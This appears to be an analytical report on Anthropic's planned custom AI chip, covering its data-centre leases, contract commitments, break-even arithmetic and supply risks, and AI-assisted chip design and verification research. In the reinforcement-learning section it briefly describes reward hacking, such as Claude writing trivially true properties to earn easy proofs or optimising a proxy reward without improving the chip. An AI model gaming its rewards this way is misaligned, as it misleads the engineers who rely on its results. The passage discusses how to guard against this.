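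*Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* (US News) relayed an 11 June report by The Information that Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary leases in the United States, totalling over 1 gigawatt, and had discussed financial support from Google. In August, *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) reported that the Australian financial group Macquarie and the Singaporean state investment fund GIC would finance new sites, which Anthropic would rent.

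The $125.2 billion of rent that Forlini reported under Anthropic Direct is probably for chips, not buildings. It covers five years, the same length as Broadcom's equipment leases, while some of the power and data centre agreements last 20 years.

Anthropic's own chip needs a data center run on Anthropic's behalf, because a cloud company rents out machines that it has chosen and installed itself. To host the chip, Amazon would have to give floor space, electricity and technicians to a competitor of Trainium. The building also has to suit the boards, racks and cooling that Anthropic designs for the chip. In a data center run on its behalf, Anthropic can set those requirements and send engineers in when the first chips fail.

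The sites under contract are large enough for the reported first run of Anthropic's chips. Cape Fear Advisors lists a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus, which the developer TeraWulf is to deliver in 2027 and 2028. The first run would roughly fill that campus.

TPUs will probably fill most of the early sites. The site leases that had not started by June begin between 2026 and 2028, and chips leased for five years would occupy those sites until 2031 to 2033. If Anthropic wants to install its own chips in 2029, it will need to keep some space free or lease more.

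An in-house chip would also be harder to finance. A company that leases TPUs to Anthropic can try to rent them to someone else if Anthropic stops paying, so the chips serve as collateral for the loan used to buy them. A chip that only runs Claude would not be useful collateral, so Anthropic would have to pay cash or find a partner to guarantee the debt, as Broadcom does for the TPUs.

### How the contracts compare with the chip's schedule

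The table shows how much Anthropic would still owe the three cloud companies at the start of 2030, just after its own chips might arrive in large numbers. It assumes that Anthropic spends the minimum evenly over each contract.

| Supplier | Length of contract (months) | Months left in January 2030 | Minimum still to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 88 | 43 | $59 billion |
| Amazon | 120 | 76 | $70 billion |
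| Microsoft | 80 | 42 | $24 billion |

The real amounts will probably be higher, since the suppliers are still building much of the capacity and spending should rise as they deliver it.

Until the contracts end, Anthropic's chip saves money only on work beyond these minimums. Suppose Anthropic owes Amazon $11 billion for a year and moves $3 billion of that work to its own chips. It still has to pay Amazon the $11 billion, unless it makes up the spending in a later year, and it has also paid for its own chips.

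There could be plenty of such work. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that demand for Claude has consistently exceeded its computing capacity and that it has underestimated its needs before. But Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its compute commitments remain. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts so it can still pay if demand disappoints. In a year of disappointing demand, Anthropic's own chips would compete with capacity it had already paid for.

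### Does the chip add to the partners' chips?

Anthropic says custom chips are one more part of its multi-chip approach, and its actions since August support this. It raised its minimum commitment to Google by nearly $7 billion between the October prospectus and the first amendment, three months after confirming the chip team. It would not have done this if it expected to stop using TPUs soon.

Even a production run ten times the size of the reported first one would provide only about a third of the capacity that Anthropic has agreed to get from Amazon, AMD and the suppliers of TPUs.

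22V Research (2026), which advises investors, forecasts that Broadcom chips will make up over 70 percent of Anthropic's computing by the end of the decade and that Nvidia's share will peak in 2027. Those Broadcom chips may not all be TPUs. 22V Research uses the term "XPUs", which can mean any custom accelerator, so its forecast could also include an Anthropic chip that Broadcom helped to design.

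This account is limited to the years the contracts cover. Anthropic can truthfully say in 2026 that its suppliers remain central and still decide in 2032 not to renew. Until about 2030, though, the account is clearly the best description of what the chip will do.

### Does it give Anthropic bargaining power?

A supplier can't charge more than the price at which its customer would switch to the next best offer. If Anthropic can make a good chip for itself, it will have an alternative to every supplier's offer. The team could help in negotiations even before then, because engineers who know what wafers, memory and packaging cost can tell how much of a quoted price is profit.

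A 1% discount on the $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for later TPUs would save at least $1.25 billion, more than twice the half a billion dollars that industry sources told Reuters it can cost to design an advanced AI chip. On these figures, design work that helped secure such a discount could be worthwhile even if Anthropic never ordered a chip in volume.

Anthropic already has some bargaining power because it can use competing offers from Google, Amazon, AMD and the companies that rent out Nvidia's GPUs, all of which offer existing chips. Its own chip adds little to that power until there are measured results, which are unlikely before 2028. By then, Anthropic may have agreed on prices for much of the capacity it needs for 2028 to 2031.

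The suppliers could also respond. Google can defer its financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon releases its money only as Anthropic reaches capacity levels under their commercial agreements, so Anthropic could receive less if it took less of Amazon's capacity. Even if they didn't respond, a supplier that can't meet demand for its chips has little reason to offer a discount.

The chip is likely to affect the contracts Anthropic signs from about 2028, but to have little effect on those it has already signed. Outsiders may never be able to measure the effect, because Anthropic redacted details such as the price of each group of chips from the contracts it published.

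### Will it replace the partners' chips?

The main reason to think Anthropic's chip could replace Trainium and TPUs is that Anthropic's building leases outlast its chip leases. A 20-year building lease spans four five-year chip leases, so Anthropic will have to choose new chips for the same hall about three times. Broadcom's leases will probably start to run out in 2031, Google's hosting agreement ends in 2033 and Amazon's in 2036. A second or third generation of Anthropic's chip could be ready for each of those dates, and Salek's record at Google suggests that Anthropic wants more than one generation.

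Anthropic also has a financial reason to prefer its own chip in its own data centers. The rent it pays Broadcom includes a profit for Broadcom and probably for Google, and a custom chip could avoid Google's share. If Broadcom is handling the design, as the October reports say, it would still earn money on each chip, so the project threatens Broadcom much less than Google.

Even so, Anthropic's chip is unlikely to completely replace Trainium and TPUs. OpenAI still plans to buy from Nvidia and AMD, although Jalapeño did well in its first tests, and Microsoft still uses other companies' chips seven years after it began designing its own. If Anthropic relied on one chip, a design error or a problem at one foundry could stop most of its growth, a risk its multi-chip approach is meant to avoid.

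An inference chip would also leave much of Anthropic's computing to other chips. Downing reports that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, and that most went on research and development. A chip that was fast at decode could run some research workloads too, such as reinforcement learning, but probably not the largest training runs.

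Sales through cloud providers also limit how far Anthropic's chip can replace Trainium and TPUs. A company that buys Claude through Amazon to keep its data in Amazon's data centres cannot use a chip in a data centre run for Anthropic. Claude therefore has to keep running well on at least some of the cloud providers' own hardware.

If Anthropic's chip replaces any existing hardware, rented Nvidia GPUs should go first. 鲍's *Anthropic自研芯片落子* presents the project as an attempt to end the dependence on Nvidia. The contracts make this order plausible. The SpaceX agreement runs out in 2029, around the time Anthropic's chip might arrive, and Anthropic can leave it much earlier. Anthropic also says that short-term computing contracts cost it significantly more than long ones for comparable capacity. The TPUs in Anthropic's own halls would come next, from 2031. Trainium is safest because it runs in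 Amazon's buildings under the longest contract.

### What Amazon could lose

Amazon would lose little revenue if Anthropic's engineers gave Trainium less attention. Anthropic would still have to pay the $110 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the yearly amount is only about 1.5 percent of Amazon's revenue. By the same calculation, the share is 4.1 percent for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and 39 percent for Broadcom.

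Amazon could lose the advice of the customer that has used Trainium most intensively. If Anthropic moved its best kernel engineers to its own chip, Amazon would learn about faults and slow operations later, perhaps too late to change the next generation of Trainium.

Annapurna has to settle the design of the 2029 Trainium in about 2026 to 2027, when Anthropic's architects will be settling their own. The few people who best understand what Claude will need in 2029 may not have enough time for both projects, and Amazon may hesitate to show its plans to a company designing a competing chip.

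Amazon depends less on Anthropic's advice about Trainium than it did in 2024, because OpenAI has also agreed to rent Trainium capacity and could report the same kinds of problems. But Amazon and Anthropic have worked together on Trainium since 2023, and a new partner could not replace that experience quickly.

Anthropic has strong reasons not to neglect Trainium. It will pay for the chips until 2036, and every improvement in how Claude runs on them gives Anthropic more computing for the same money. If its own chip is late, it will need Trainium even more. The most likely change is that Anthropic will keep tuning Claude for the current generation but tell Amazon less about what it wants from later ones.

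The three suppliers disclose different amounts about their largest AI customer in their regular reports to investors. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon names Anthropic in its latest quarterly report, while Broadcom refers only to "our customer" and Alphabet to "a private company". Broadcom's investors have the most reason to ask for more detail, because Anthropic's payments are so large compared with Broadcom's revenue. They also need to know whether Broadcom is the design partner for Anthropic's chip, since that determines whether the chip would take business from Broadcom or bring it more.

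## When a chip of one's own pays for itself

Designing an advanced AI chip costs roughly half a billion dollars, according to industry sources who spoke to Reuters. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on compute in less than five days. Anthropic can easily afford to develop a chip, but the chip will save money only if it runs enough of Claude's workload and is ready before rented hardware becomes as cheap.

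### What the half a billion dollars covers

Cherney and Seetharaman attributed the cost to employing skilled engineers and making sure that manufacturing has no defects, but did not break the figure down further. In August, Cherney and Hu put design costs for a single generation in the hundreds of millions of dollars (*Exclusive-Anthropic in talks with chip start up MatX*). $500 million would add $2,500 to the cost of each chip if Anthropic made only the 200,000 in the unconfirmed October reports, and $250 if it made two million.

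The figure probably leaves out most of the software. Suppose 100 engineers write compilers and kernels for the chip, each paid about $400,000 a year before shares. Shares made up $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion that Anthropic spent on staff in the third quarter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s compute costs rose to 58% of revenue last quarter, filing shows* (2026). If shares made up the same proportion of the engineers' pay, the 100 engineers would cost about $110 million a year, or well over $300 million during three years of development.

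Anthropic would also have to pay for each later generation. At the same price per design, a new one every two years would cost $250 million a year. Some designs never reach volume production. Meta, Microsoft and Tesla each abandoned at least one. If half of all designs failed, a company would spend an average of $1 billion per working design.

Manufacturing costs even more than design. Anthropic would have to reserve wafers, memory and packaging long before the finished chips arrived, and suppliers may want part of the payment in advance. Assuming each chip cost $5,000 to make, 200,000 chips would cost $1 billion, twice as much as the design. Anthropic would otherwise spend that money on someone else's chips, so it is not an extra cost if the design works, but Anthropic could lose it if the design fails.

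赵, in *OpenAI和Anthropic都要“自研芯片”，除了成本，还有其他原因？*, relays advice from Deutsche Bank analysts that OpenAI and Anthropic should not wait too long to go public, partly because custom chips and data centres need so much long-term capital. A first chip alone would not strain Anthropic's finances. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

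### Which profits Anthropic would stop paying

The price of a finished accelerator covers the cost of making it and the seller's gross profit, out of which the seller pays for design work. If Anthropic designed its own chip, it would avoid paying the gross profit of Nvidia, AMD or Google but would take on the design costs. It would still pay the profits of the foundry, the memory makers, the packaging firm, the design partner and the companies that build the racks and data centres. Memory makers can charge high prices while high-bandwidth memory is scarce.

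Anthropic can avoid paying the cloud companies' profits without its own chip by installing TPUs in data centres that other firms run for it, and it has begun to do so. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic will in some cases buy the chips for these sites itself, and Cherney and Hu report that it plans to buy $36 billion worth from Google. The fair comparison for Anthropic's chip is therefore a TPU in the same building, which is cheaper than a GPU rented from a cloud company.

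Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80 percent of a data centre's cost, or $80 of every $100 spent. Suppose $60 of that goes on accelerators and the seller's gross margin is 60 percent. The accelerators then cost $24 to make. If Anthropic could make equivalent ones for the same $24 and paid a design partner another $6, it would save $30. If the seller's margin were only 30 percent, the accelerators would cost $42 to make, and Anthropic would save $12 after paying the partner the same $6.

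Anthropic redacted its chip prices from the contracts it published, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth. The saving is probably largest relative to Nvidia's GPUs, whose rental prices rose sharply in 2026, and smaller relative to Trainium, which already competes with those GPUs on price. A chip that fits Claude well could save more, because Anthropic would need fewer chips for the same work.

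### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (Rowan, 2026). It spent $5.6 billion of that in the second quarter, and a further $9.9 billion in the third. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the total for 2023 at $433 million.

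According to the estimate Downing reported, serving customers took less than a third of the first-half total. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of the tokens sold to customers at $2.4 billion, or about 27 percent. Most of the rest went to research and development. Serving customers was therefore not Anthropic's largest computing cost, which weakens SiliconANGLE's argument for expecting an inference chip.

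A chip that could only handle customers' requests could replace about a quarter of the computing bill, or $6 billion a year at the second-quarter rate. The amount would be smaller still because some customers need Claude to run in Amazon's or Google's own data centres.

But the accounts divide spending by purpose, and research also includes a lot of inference, in reinforcement learning and in testing new models. If half of research spending went to inference, an inference chip could in principle do more than 60 percent of Anthropic's computing. Anthropic has not published the share of research spending that goes to inference. That share matters more to the value of an inference chip than the split between customers and research does.

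Savings from a chip that could also do large training runs would apply to the whole computing bill. This may be why Anthropic talked to MatX, a start-up founded by former TPU engineers that is developing a training chip. Cherney and Hu took the talks as a sign that Anthropic might want a training chip, though their sources said it could make an inference chip as well.

### The break-even calculation

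A chip pays for itself once its total savings equal its development cost:

years to break even = development cost ÷ (annual compute spending × share of work moved × saving on that work)

At its second-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $22.4 billion a year. If 5 percent of the work this pays for moved to a chip that does it for 30 percent less, Anthropic would save $336 million a year on $1.12 billion of work. A chip that cost $500 million to develop would then pay for itself about 1.5 years after reaching full use. If it reached full use at the beginning of 2030, Anthropic would break even in the middle of 2031.

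Five percent is a reasonable share for a first generation, since the reported first run would add about 3.5 percent to the capacity in Anthropic's largest agreements. That five percent is also nearly a fifth of the work of serving customers. The 30 percent saving is much less certain. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Development cost | Annual compute spending | Share moved | Saving | Years to break even |
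|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $22.4 billion | 5% | 30% | 1.5 |
| $500 million | $22.4 billion | 5% | 10% | 4.5 |
| $500 million | $22.4 billion | 1% | 30% | 7.4 |
| $1.5 billion | $22.4 billion | 5% | 30% | 4.5 |
| $500 million | $39.6 billion | 5% | 30% | 0.8 |
| $1.5 billion | $39.6 billion | 5% | 10% | 7.6 |

The $39.6 billion is four times the third-quarter bill. A development cost of $1.5 billion would allow for a failed first design and $500 million of software.

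Growth in Anthropic's compute spending would shorten the break-even time most. Its contracts already require payments of $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026, and at that rate the assumptions in the first row give a break-even time of about six months. You found that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year. That growth cannot continue until 2030, because spending would pass $2 trillion a year before the end of 2029, but spending will almost certainly be much higher by then than it is now.

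Anthropic's contracts limit how much work it can move to its own chip. Tully counts seven agreements worth $630 billion, and 70 percent of that amount is non-cancellable. Anthropic should be able to move 5 percent of its work while those agreements last, but moving half would leave it paying for chips it did not use.

The calculation also treats development as a one-time cost. If Anthropic spent $250 million a year on later generations, only $86 million of the $336 million annual saving would remain. A programme that moved 5 percent of the second-quarter workload would therefore barely be worth running. To justify itself, it would need either the higher compute spending of later years or a larger share of the workload.

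### What a delay costs

Rented hardware improves while Anthropic develops its chip. Suppose Anthropic plans a chip that will do a given amount of work for $70 when rented hardware would cost $100. If rented hardware does 40 percent more work per dollar each year and the chip is a year late, the same work will cost about $71 on rented hardware. The saving falls from 30 percent to 2 percent (1 − 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.02).

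The next table applies this to the $500 million chip and $1.12 billion of work a year.

| Delay | Cost compared with rented hardware | Saving | Years to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 83% | 17% | 2.6 |
| 1 year | 98% | 2% | 22 |
| 18 months | 116% | None | Never |

No chip stays in use for 22 years, so Anthropic would never recover the development cost after a one-year delay. A single serious error in the first silicon can cause a delay of that length, and so can optimistic planning. 赵 gives 18 to 24 months as the usual time from design to volume production, while OpenAI's programme will have taken more than three years from its first hires. A company that budgeted for two years and took three would lose nearly all of its saving, even if nothing unusual went wrong.

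The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of 40 percent. At 20 percent a year, a one-year delay would still leave a saving of 16 percent. Prices can also rise, as they did for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in early 2026. During a shortage, a late chip might save as much per unit of work as an early one, although Anthropic would not have had it when it needed it most.

The value of Anthropic's chip depends mainly on how it compares with the hardware the company could lease on the day the chip is ready. Improvements in rented hardware after the chips are installed matter less, because a company that leases TPUs for five years will also still be using them when better chips come out.

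Anthropic seems to value time highly. It discussed buying MatX for roughly $7 billion to speed up its chip work, according to two people briefed on the matter. A third person said the talks had turned to a partnership, and by late August they were no longer active. Reuters could not learn why. At $336 million a year in savings, Anthropic would need about 21 years to recover $7 billion, so it must have been considering a much larger programme or valued MatX's engineers and technology for reasons other than cost. If it moved a quarter of a $39.6 billion bill to its own chips and saved 30 percent on that portion, it would recover the $7 billion in about 2.4 years.

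### Optimists and sceptics

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, is among the most optimistic about the gains from custom chips. In an interview 赵 cites, Patel argued that improving one layer, such as the chip or the kernels, might double efficiency, while designing the model, kernels and chip together could achieve far more than the product of the separate gains. If he is even partly right, a 30 percent saving is modest. But Patel gave no measured result to support the claim, and a developer can get some of these gains on chips it buys, as DeepSeek did.

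Patel also said Anthropic's models are denser than OpenAI's, meaning they use more of their weights for each token. On this account, training on GPUs would probably be a poor choice for Anthropic, as would TPUs for OpenAI. This supports fitting chips to models, but it weakens the case for Anthropic's own chip, because a new chip has less to improve if the TPU already suits Claude.

Falling prices are another argument for the chip. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If OpenAI can serve its models more cheaply on Jalapeño, Anthropic will have to lower its own costs or accept thinner margins.

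The best evidence for the sceptics also comes from Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues found that it only matched Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, in tokens per dollar, so even an exceptionally fast first project gave no clear saving, at least before further tuning. Nvidia releases a new generation about once a year, and Anthropic's chip will have to compete with the one on sale in 2029.

The sceptics also worry about software, and Patel partly agrees with them. Patel argues that Nvidia's advantage comes less from CUDA, its programming system, than from the many models and programs that others have already adapted to its hardware. This is a bigger problem for a company that sells chips than for Anthropic, which only has to run Claude. But Anthropic would have to write all the software itself, and only its own chips would benefit.

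Nvidia can spread the cost of a design over millions of chips. At only 200,000 chips, Anthropic's design and software cost per chip could use up much of the margin it avoids paying.

The most serious objection to designing a chip in-house may be distraction, which was Elon Musk's reason for closing Tesla's Dojo project. If Anthropic moved 5 percent of its computing work to its own chip and saved 30 percent on that work, its whole compute bill would fall by 1.5 percent. Making Claude run 1.5 percent more efficiently on all the chips Anthropic already uses would save as much, and engineers could do it years earlier. But such gains may be hard to find, because Anthropic has been tuning its software for those chips for years.

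The optimists have the better case if Anthropic's spending keeps growing and the chip is on time, because running even a small share of the company's computing work on it would then quickly pay for the design. The sceptics are right that a first chip could easily save nothing. Anthropic can limit that loss by testing working silicon before it decides on a large production order.

### When guaranteed supply is worth more than a saving

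A chip that costs as much to run as rented hardware could still be worthwhile if Anthropic could not rent enough. Nvidia told investors in August that its processors would be in short supply through 2027, and Cherney and Hu suggested that a custom chip could help protect Anthropic from the shortage.

A shortage of capacity has already cost Anthropic money. Rijo reports that in the third quarter it bought $5.0 billion of compute, about half of its total, under more expensive short-term contracts. Anthropic gave this as one of the two main reasons for its $567 million operating loss, along with $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Assuming short-term compute cost 25 percent more, Anthropic paid an extra $1 billion that quarter, about 12 times what the chip in the first example would save in the same period.

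Lost sales can cost even more. Anthropic earned $1.72 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter, including compute for research as well as for customers. If its own chips provided $1.12 billion of computing a year that it could not otherwise get, and that computing earned the same revenue per dollar, revenue would exceed the compute cost by about $800 million a year. The chips would then repay a $500 million design cost after seven or eight months of shortage.

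If all the extra capacity went to customers, the return could be much higher. Revenue in the first half was nearly seven times the cost of serving those customers, so a single month might be enough. Both results are probably too high, because they leave out other costs and assume the extra capacity would earn as much as the existing capacity. Anthropic could also respond to a shortage by taking chips from research first.

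The third-quarter bill is good evidence that having capacity ready is valuable, but weaker evidence that Anthropic should make its own chip. Anthropic has to order its own chips a year or more ahead, as it does with TPUs. If it underestimated demand again, it would have too few of both. It expects to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centres open, which does not require a custom chip.

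A custom chip also protects Anthropic against suppliers keeping scarce chips for themselves, a danger Forlini reported. A long contract offers some protection, but Google and Amazon still decide how many chips to make and who gets the ones they have not yet promised. With its own design, Anthropic could buy wafers and memory directly.

Anthropic could treat the $500 million development cost as insurance against a shortage in 2029 or 2030. At the third-quarter rate, that is about 1.3 percent of a year's compute spending. The price is reasonable, but the design would protect Anthropic only if it also reserved manufacturing capacity, including wafers and memory.

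## November 2026, Claude's part in designing the chip

Skilled engineers are one of the main costs of designing a chip. On 3 November 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors* reported that Anthropic was telling investors ahead of its share offering that Claude can save engineers time. According to TMTPost's summary of the story, *Anthropic据报利用Claude模型辅助自研芯片设计*, Anthropic's 15-person chip team already uses Claude for engineering and design.

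Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude could shorten chip design, compared with how long they think conventional design takes at large companies such as Nvidia and AMD. EconoTimes noted that they did not have measured times from equivalent projects, and neither EconoTimes nor TMTPost gives a figure for the time saved. Both sides of the comparison are uncertain, because the engineers had to estimate their competitors' schedules and have not yet finished a chip at Anthropic. But Anthropic required applicants to have shipped a chip before, so the team should know roughly how long each stage takes.

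Anthropic had a strong reason to present Claude's work favourably. It discussed the estimate at investor meetings, and ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) reported on 18 November that the company was about to go public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company that misleads investors before a share offering can be sued, so Anthropic probably didn't invent the saving, but it could choose which results to show.

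24/7 Wall St. went beyond the reported facts when it commented that 15 people are reportedly enough "when the model does the design work". The post it relayed said only that Claude was speeding up that work. The outlet also wrote that Anthropic had not publicly announced a chip programme, although the company had confirmed one three months earlier. Anthropic has not announced any plan to sell its design tools.

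### Training Claude to design chips

Anthropic was preparing Claude for this work before it confirmed the chip team. On 13 July it published a job advert, *Research Engineer, Chip Design RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026), for the group that uses reinforcement learning to make Claude better at coding. The engineer would create tasks and automatic scoring for writing hardware code, verifying it and improving its physical layout. The work would feed into "research and production training runs", so customers who design chips could benefit too.

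SiliconANGLE wrote that the project would particularly emphasize formal verification, the method that proves a design correct. Anthropic mentioned it only in brackets, as one part of verification, and gave the other two kinds of work equal weight.

In August, Anthropic was still unsure how much Claude could help. In its main listing for silicon engineers, it wanted them to find out "what Claude can genuinely accelerate". One sample project was to try Claude on reviewing code, sorting through gaps in test coverage or looking for contradictions in a specification, and then to report "honestly on what it did and did not do". The team therefore had at most about three months to run such trials before investors heard about the results.

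### How formal verification works

Suppose a chip holds pending memory requests in a queue with four places, and a 3-bit counter records how many places are full. The counter can store any number from 0 to 7, but a number above 4 would mean a new request had overwritten an old one. The engineers want to prove that the counter never goes above 4.

On each clock tick, a request may arrive, one may leave, both may happen, or neither. The circuit accepts an arrival only when the counter is below 4 and allows a departure only when it is above 0. The queue starts empty, and the counter can reach five values, 0 to 4. With four combinations of events for each value, there are 20 cases, and none leads to 5. The property therefore holds after a sequence of requests of any length.

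Suppose an engineer changes the circuit so that it accepts a new request when the queue is full if another request is due to leave on the same tick. This works unless the memory stalls and the departing request has to stay. With the stall signal included, there are 40 cases, and one of them takes the counter from 4 to 5. A formal tool finds that case and shows the engineer the shortest sequence that leads to it, which is four arrivals followed by the faulty tick.

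Random simulation would soon find a bug as simple as this, but it can miss one that depends on several rare events. If five independent events each happen on one tick in a thousand, all five coincide about once in a thousand trillion ticks. An emulator running at 50 megahertz would need nearly eight months, on average, to reach that combination.

Each additional bit of storage doubles the number of possible states, so a block with only 300 bits has more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Formal tools use logic to reason about huge groups of states together, although SiliconANGLE's description implies that they simulate each state separately. On a large block, they may still run out of time or memory, so engineers save them for small, critical blocks. One of Anthropic's sample projects is to decide "where formal earns its keep versus simulation".

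The proof is automatic, but engineers have to decide which properties to prove. They usually write them in SystemVerilog Assertions, a language that *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) says is used in about 80 percent of projects that check designs this way. To write a property, an engineer may have to combine information from text, tables and timing diagrams, some of it ambiguous.

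Language models can read such documents quickly, but they often name the wrong signals or leave out timing conditions. *From Language to Logic* (Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar, 2026) addresses this with an AI agent that first searches the design for the relevant signals. The agent then writes a property, runs a commercial formal tool on it and uses the result to correct its work, for up to three rounds. Removing the search, the formal tools or the correction rounds made the results worse.

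### Why checkable results suit reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on many scored attempts, so the scoring has to be quick and reliable. A formal verification tool returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer, so nobody has to read the model's work to grade it, and a wrong design gets no reward for looking convincing. Simulators and layout tools also give automatic scores, though passing a simulation is weaker evidence than a proof.

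Claude could still learn to cheat. If it had to write its own properties, it could get an easy proof by claiming that a 3-bit counter never goes above 7, which is true of every 3-bit counter. Engineers can discourage this by planting bugs in a design and rewarding only the properties that expose them.

Speed is also a problem, which is probably why Anthropic wanted someone to work on "EDA-tool latency optimization and proxy rewards". Suppose training requires 10,000 attempts and Anthropic has 100 machines to score them. Scoring takes about 17 minutes if each check takes ten seconds, but about six weeks if each attempt needs a ten-hour layout run. A proxy reward replaces the slow check with a quick estimate, such as total wire length. However, the model may learn to improve its score on the estimate without improving the chip.

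### Writing hardware code

AI systems had largely solved the older tests of hardware coding by 2024. *RTL-BenchLS* notes that two agent systems from that year, MAGE and VerilogCoder, passed more than 90 percent of VerilogEval, a standard set of problems. *From Natural Language to Silicon* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models on 202 problems from VerilogEval and a similar set. These problems ask for small designs, such as counters and arithmetic circuits. The benchmarks' own answers to seven of them fail either simulation or conversion into logic gates.

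*RTL-BenchLS* (2026) is a harder test, with more than 17,000 cases across 12 tasks. The tasks include completing and debugging code as well as writing it from a specification, and some involve whole projects.

Code that passes a simulation can still make a poor chip. *Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation* (2026) tested 32 models and measured the quality of the hardware their code produced. Simulation results overstated how ready the code was by up to 15 points on the paper's quality index, and the best model scored 4.7 times as high as the worst. The paper also distinguishes between a model's first attempt and its best of several. The second measure may be more useful for a team with good automatic checks, which can discard the failures.

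In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had simplified an arithmetic circuit in the matrix unit of the TPU, Google's AI chip. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose changes to code and automatic tests to select the best ones. It removed some unnecessary bits from the circuit, TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google included the change in a forthcoming chip. The gain was small, and Google DeepMind acknowledged that its ordinary design software had independently found the same saving at a later stage.

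### From a specification to a layout

AI agents have also taken small processors from a written description to a layout. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave their system a 219-word list of requirements. Within 12 hours and without human help, it produced several versions of a simple processor, including the logic, the tests and a layout file in the format that foundries use. The processor could run at 1.48 gigahertz and was about as fast as a low-cost Intel laptop chip from 2011.

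This processor measures 70 by 70 micrometres, so the largest die a foundry can print could hold about 175,000 copies of it. That ratio exaggerates the difference in difficulty, since an AI accelerator is mostly repeated blocks. But unlike a tiny processor, an accelerator also needs fast links, memory connections and a way to supply more than a thousand watts of power.

A later paper, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), reports that the first system reasoned poorly about architecture, did not understand signal timing well and needed very precise instructions. Others in the industry pointed out that its AI models might have been trained on open-source processors of the same kind. The new version spent 80 hours building an inference accelerator for TurboQuant, a method of compressing the key-value cache. The accelerator is better evidence for Anthropic's purposes because the task is closer to its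 own and there are probably fewer finished designs to copy.

In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents extended a simple processor, but a human still set the goals, suggested directions, approved the results and decided when to stop. Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT models coordinated some of the runs, and a smaller model did most of the detailed work. The smaller model's work went through 115 simulations and 40 trial implementations for a reprogrammable chip, but only four runs on the physical board. Agents can reject most bad ideas with quick checks before anyone spends time on a slow check.

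### Physical design at Nvidia

Nvidia reports the largest time saving for a single task. Whenever it moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw its library of standard cells, the small building blocks of a chip's logic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*, the work used to take eight engineers ten months and now takes one GPU one night.

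*How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* explains the method, which also uses reinforcement learning. A program checks each cell against manufacturing rules, such as the minimum distance between wires. The agent gets a reward for every violation it fixes and a small penalty for every step. The finished cells match or beat human designs in size, power use and speed. A second Nvidia system designs arithmetic circuits and is rewarded for making them small while keeping them fast enough.

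Nvidia's tool for redrawing cells saves 80 engineer-months of work, but the company's GPUs may not reach customers ten months earlier, because engineers can redraw cells while others work on the logic. Anthropic may gain nothing from a similar tool, since it can use a foundry's ready-made cells. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, thinks AI is still a long way from designing a chip without people.

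Nvidia's results also complicate the estimate that Anthropic gave investors, because Anthropic's engineers compared Claude with traditional workflows, while Nvidia is trying to use AI at every stage. AMD wants AI agents to help make its engineers ten times as productive over time, according to its *Becoming a 10x Productivity Engineer*. Anthropic's advantage over both companies will therefore be smaller than its advantage over traditional workflows.

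### The dispute over AlphaChip

The best-known claim about AI in physical design is still disputed after five years. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a reinforcement learning system, later named AlphaChip, could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, with layouts as good as those of human experts or better. AlphaChip places one block at a time and receives its main reward only after it has placed them all. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) says the system therefore needs many examples to learn which placements were good.

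Other researchers tried to reproduce the results and found that older methods did as well or better. Google replied in 2024 that the critics had not first trained AlphaChip on earlier designs and had given it far too little computing power. Google also said it had used AlphaChip for several generations of TPU.

The critics then repeated their tests in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised). This time they tested AlphaChip both trained from scratch and in the pre-trained version Google released in August 2024. They compared it with an improved form of simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout and keeps them by increasingly strict criteria. On a test design with 532 blocks, simulated annealing produced shorter wiring in much less time. As of November 2025, the critics knew of no published independent reproduction of Google's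 original claims.

Google's researchers answer that AlphaChip has handled blocks of this size in real products. Both sides may be right, because a method can be useful inside Google without being better than the best alternative. But the critics have stronger evidence on public test designs. Outsiders cannot check the production results without Google's confidential TPU layouts, and Anthropic's estimate is similarly hard to check.

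### Writing kernels

AI can speed up the software that runs on existing chips. In the same 2025 work, AlphaEvolve made an important kernel used in training Gemini 23 percent faster on average. This cut Gemini's total training time by only 1 percent because the kernel accounts for a small part of training.

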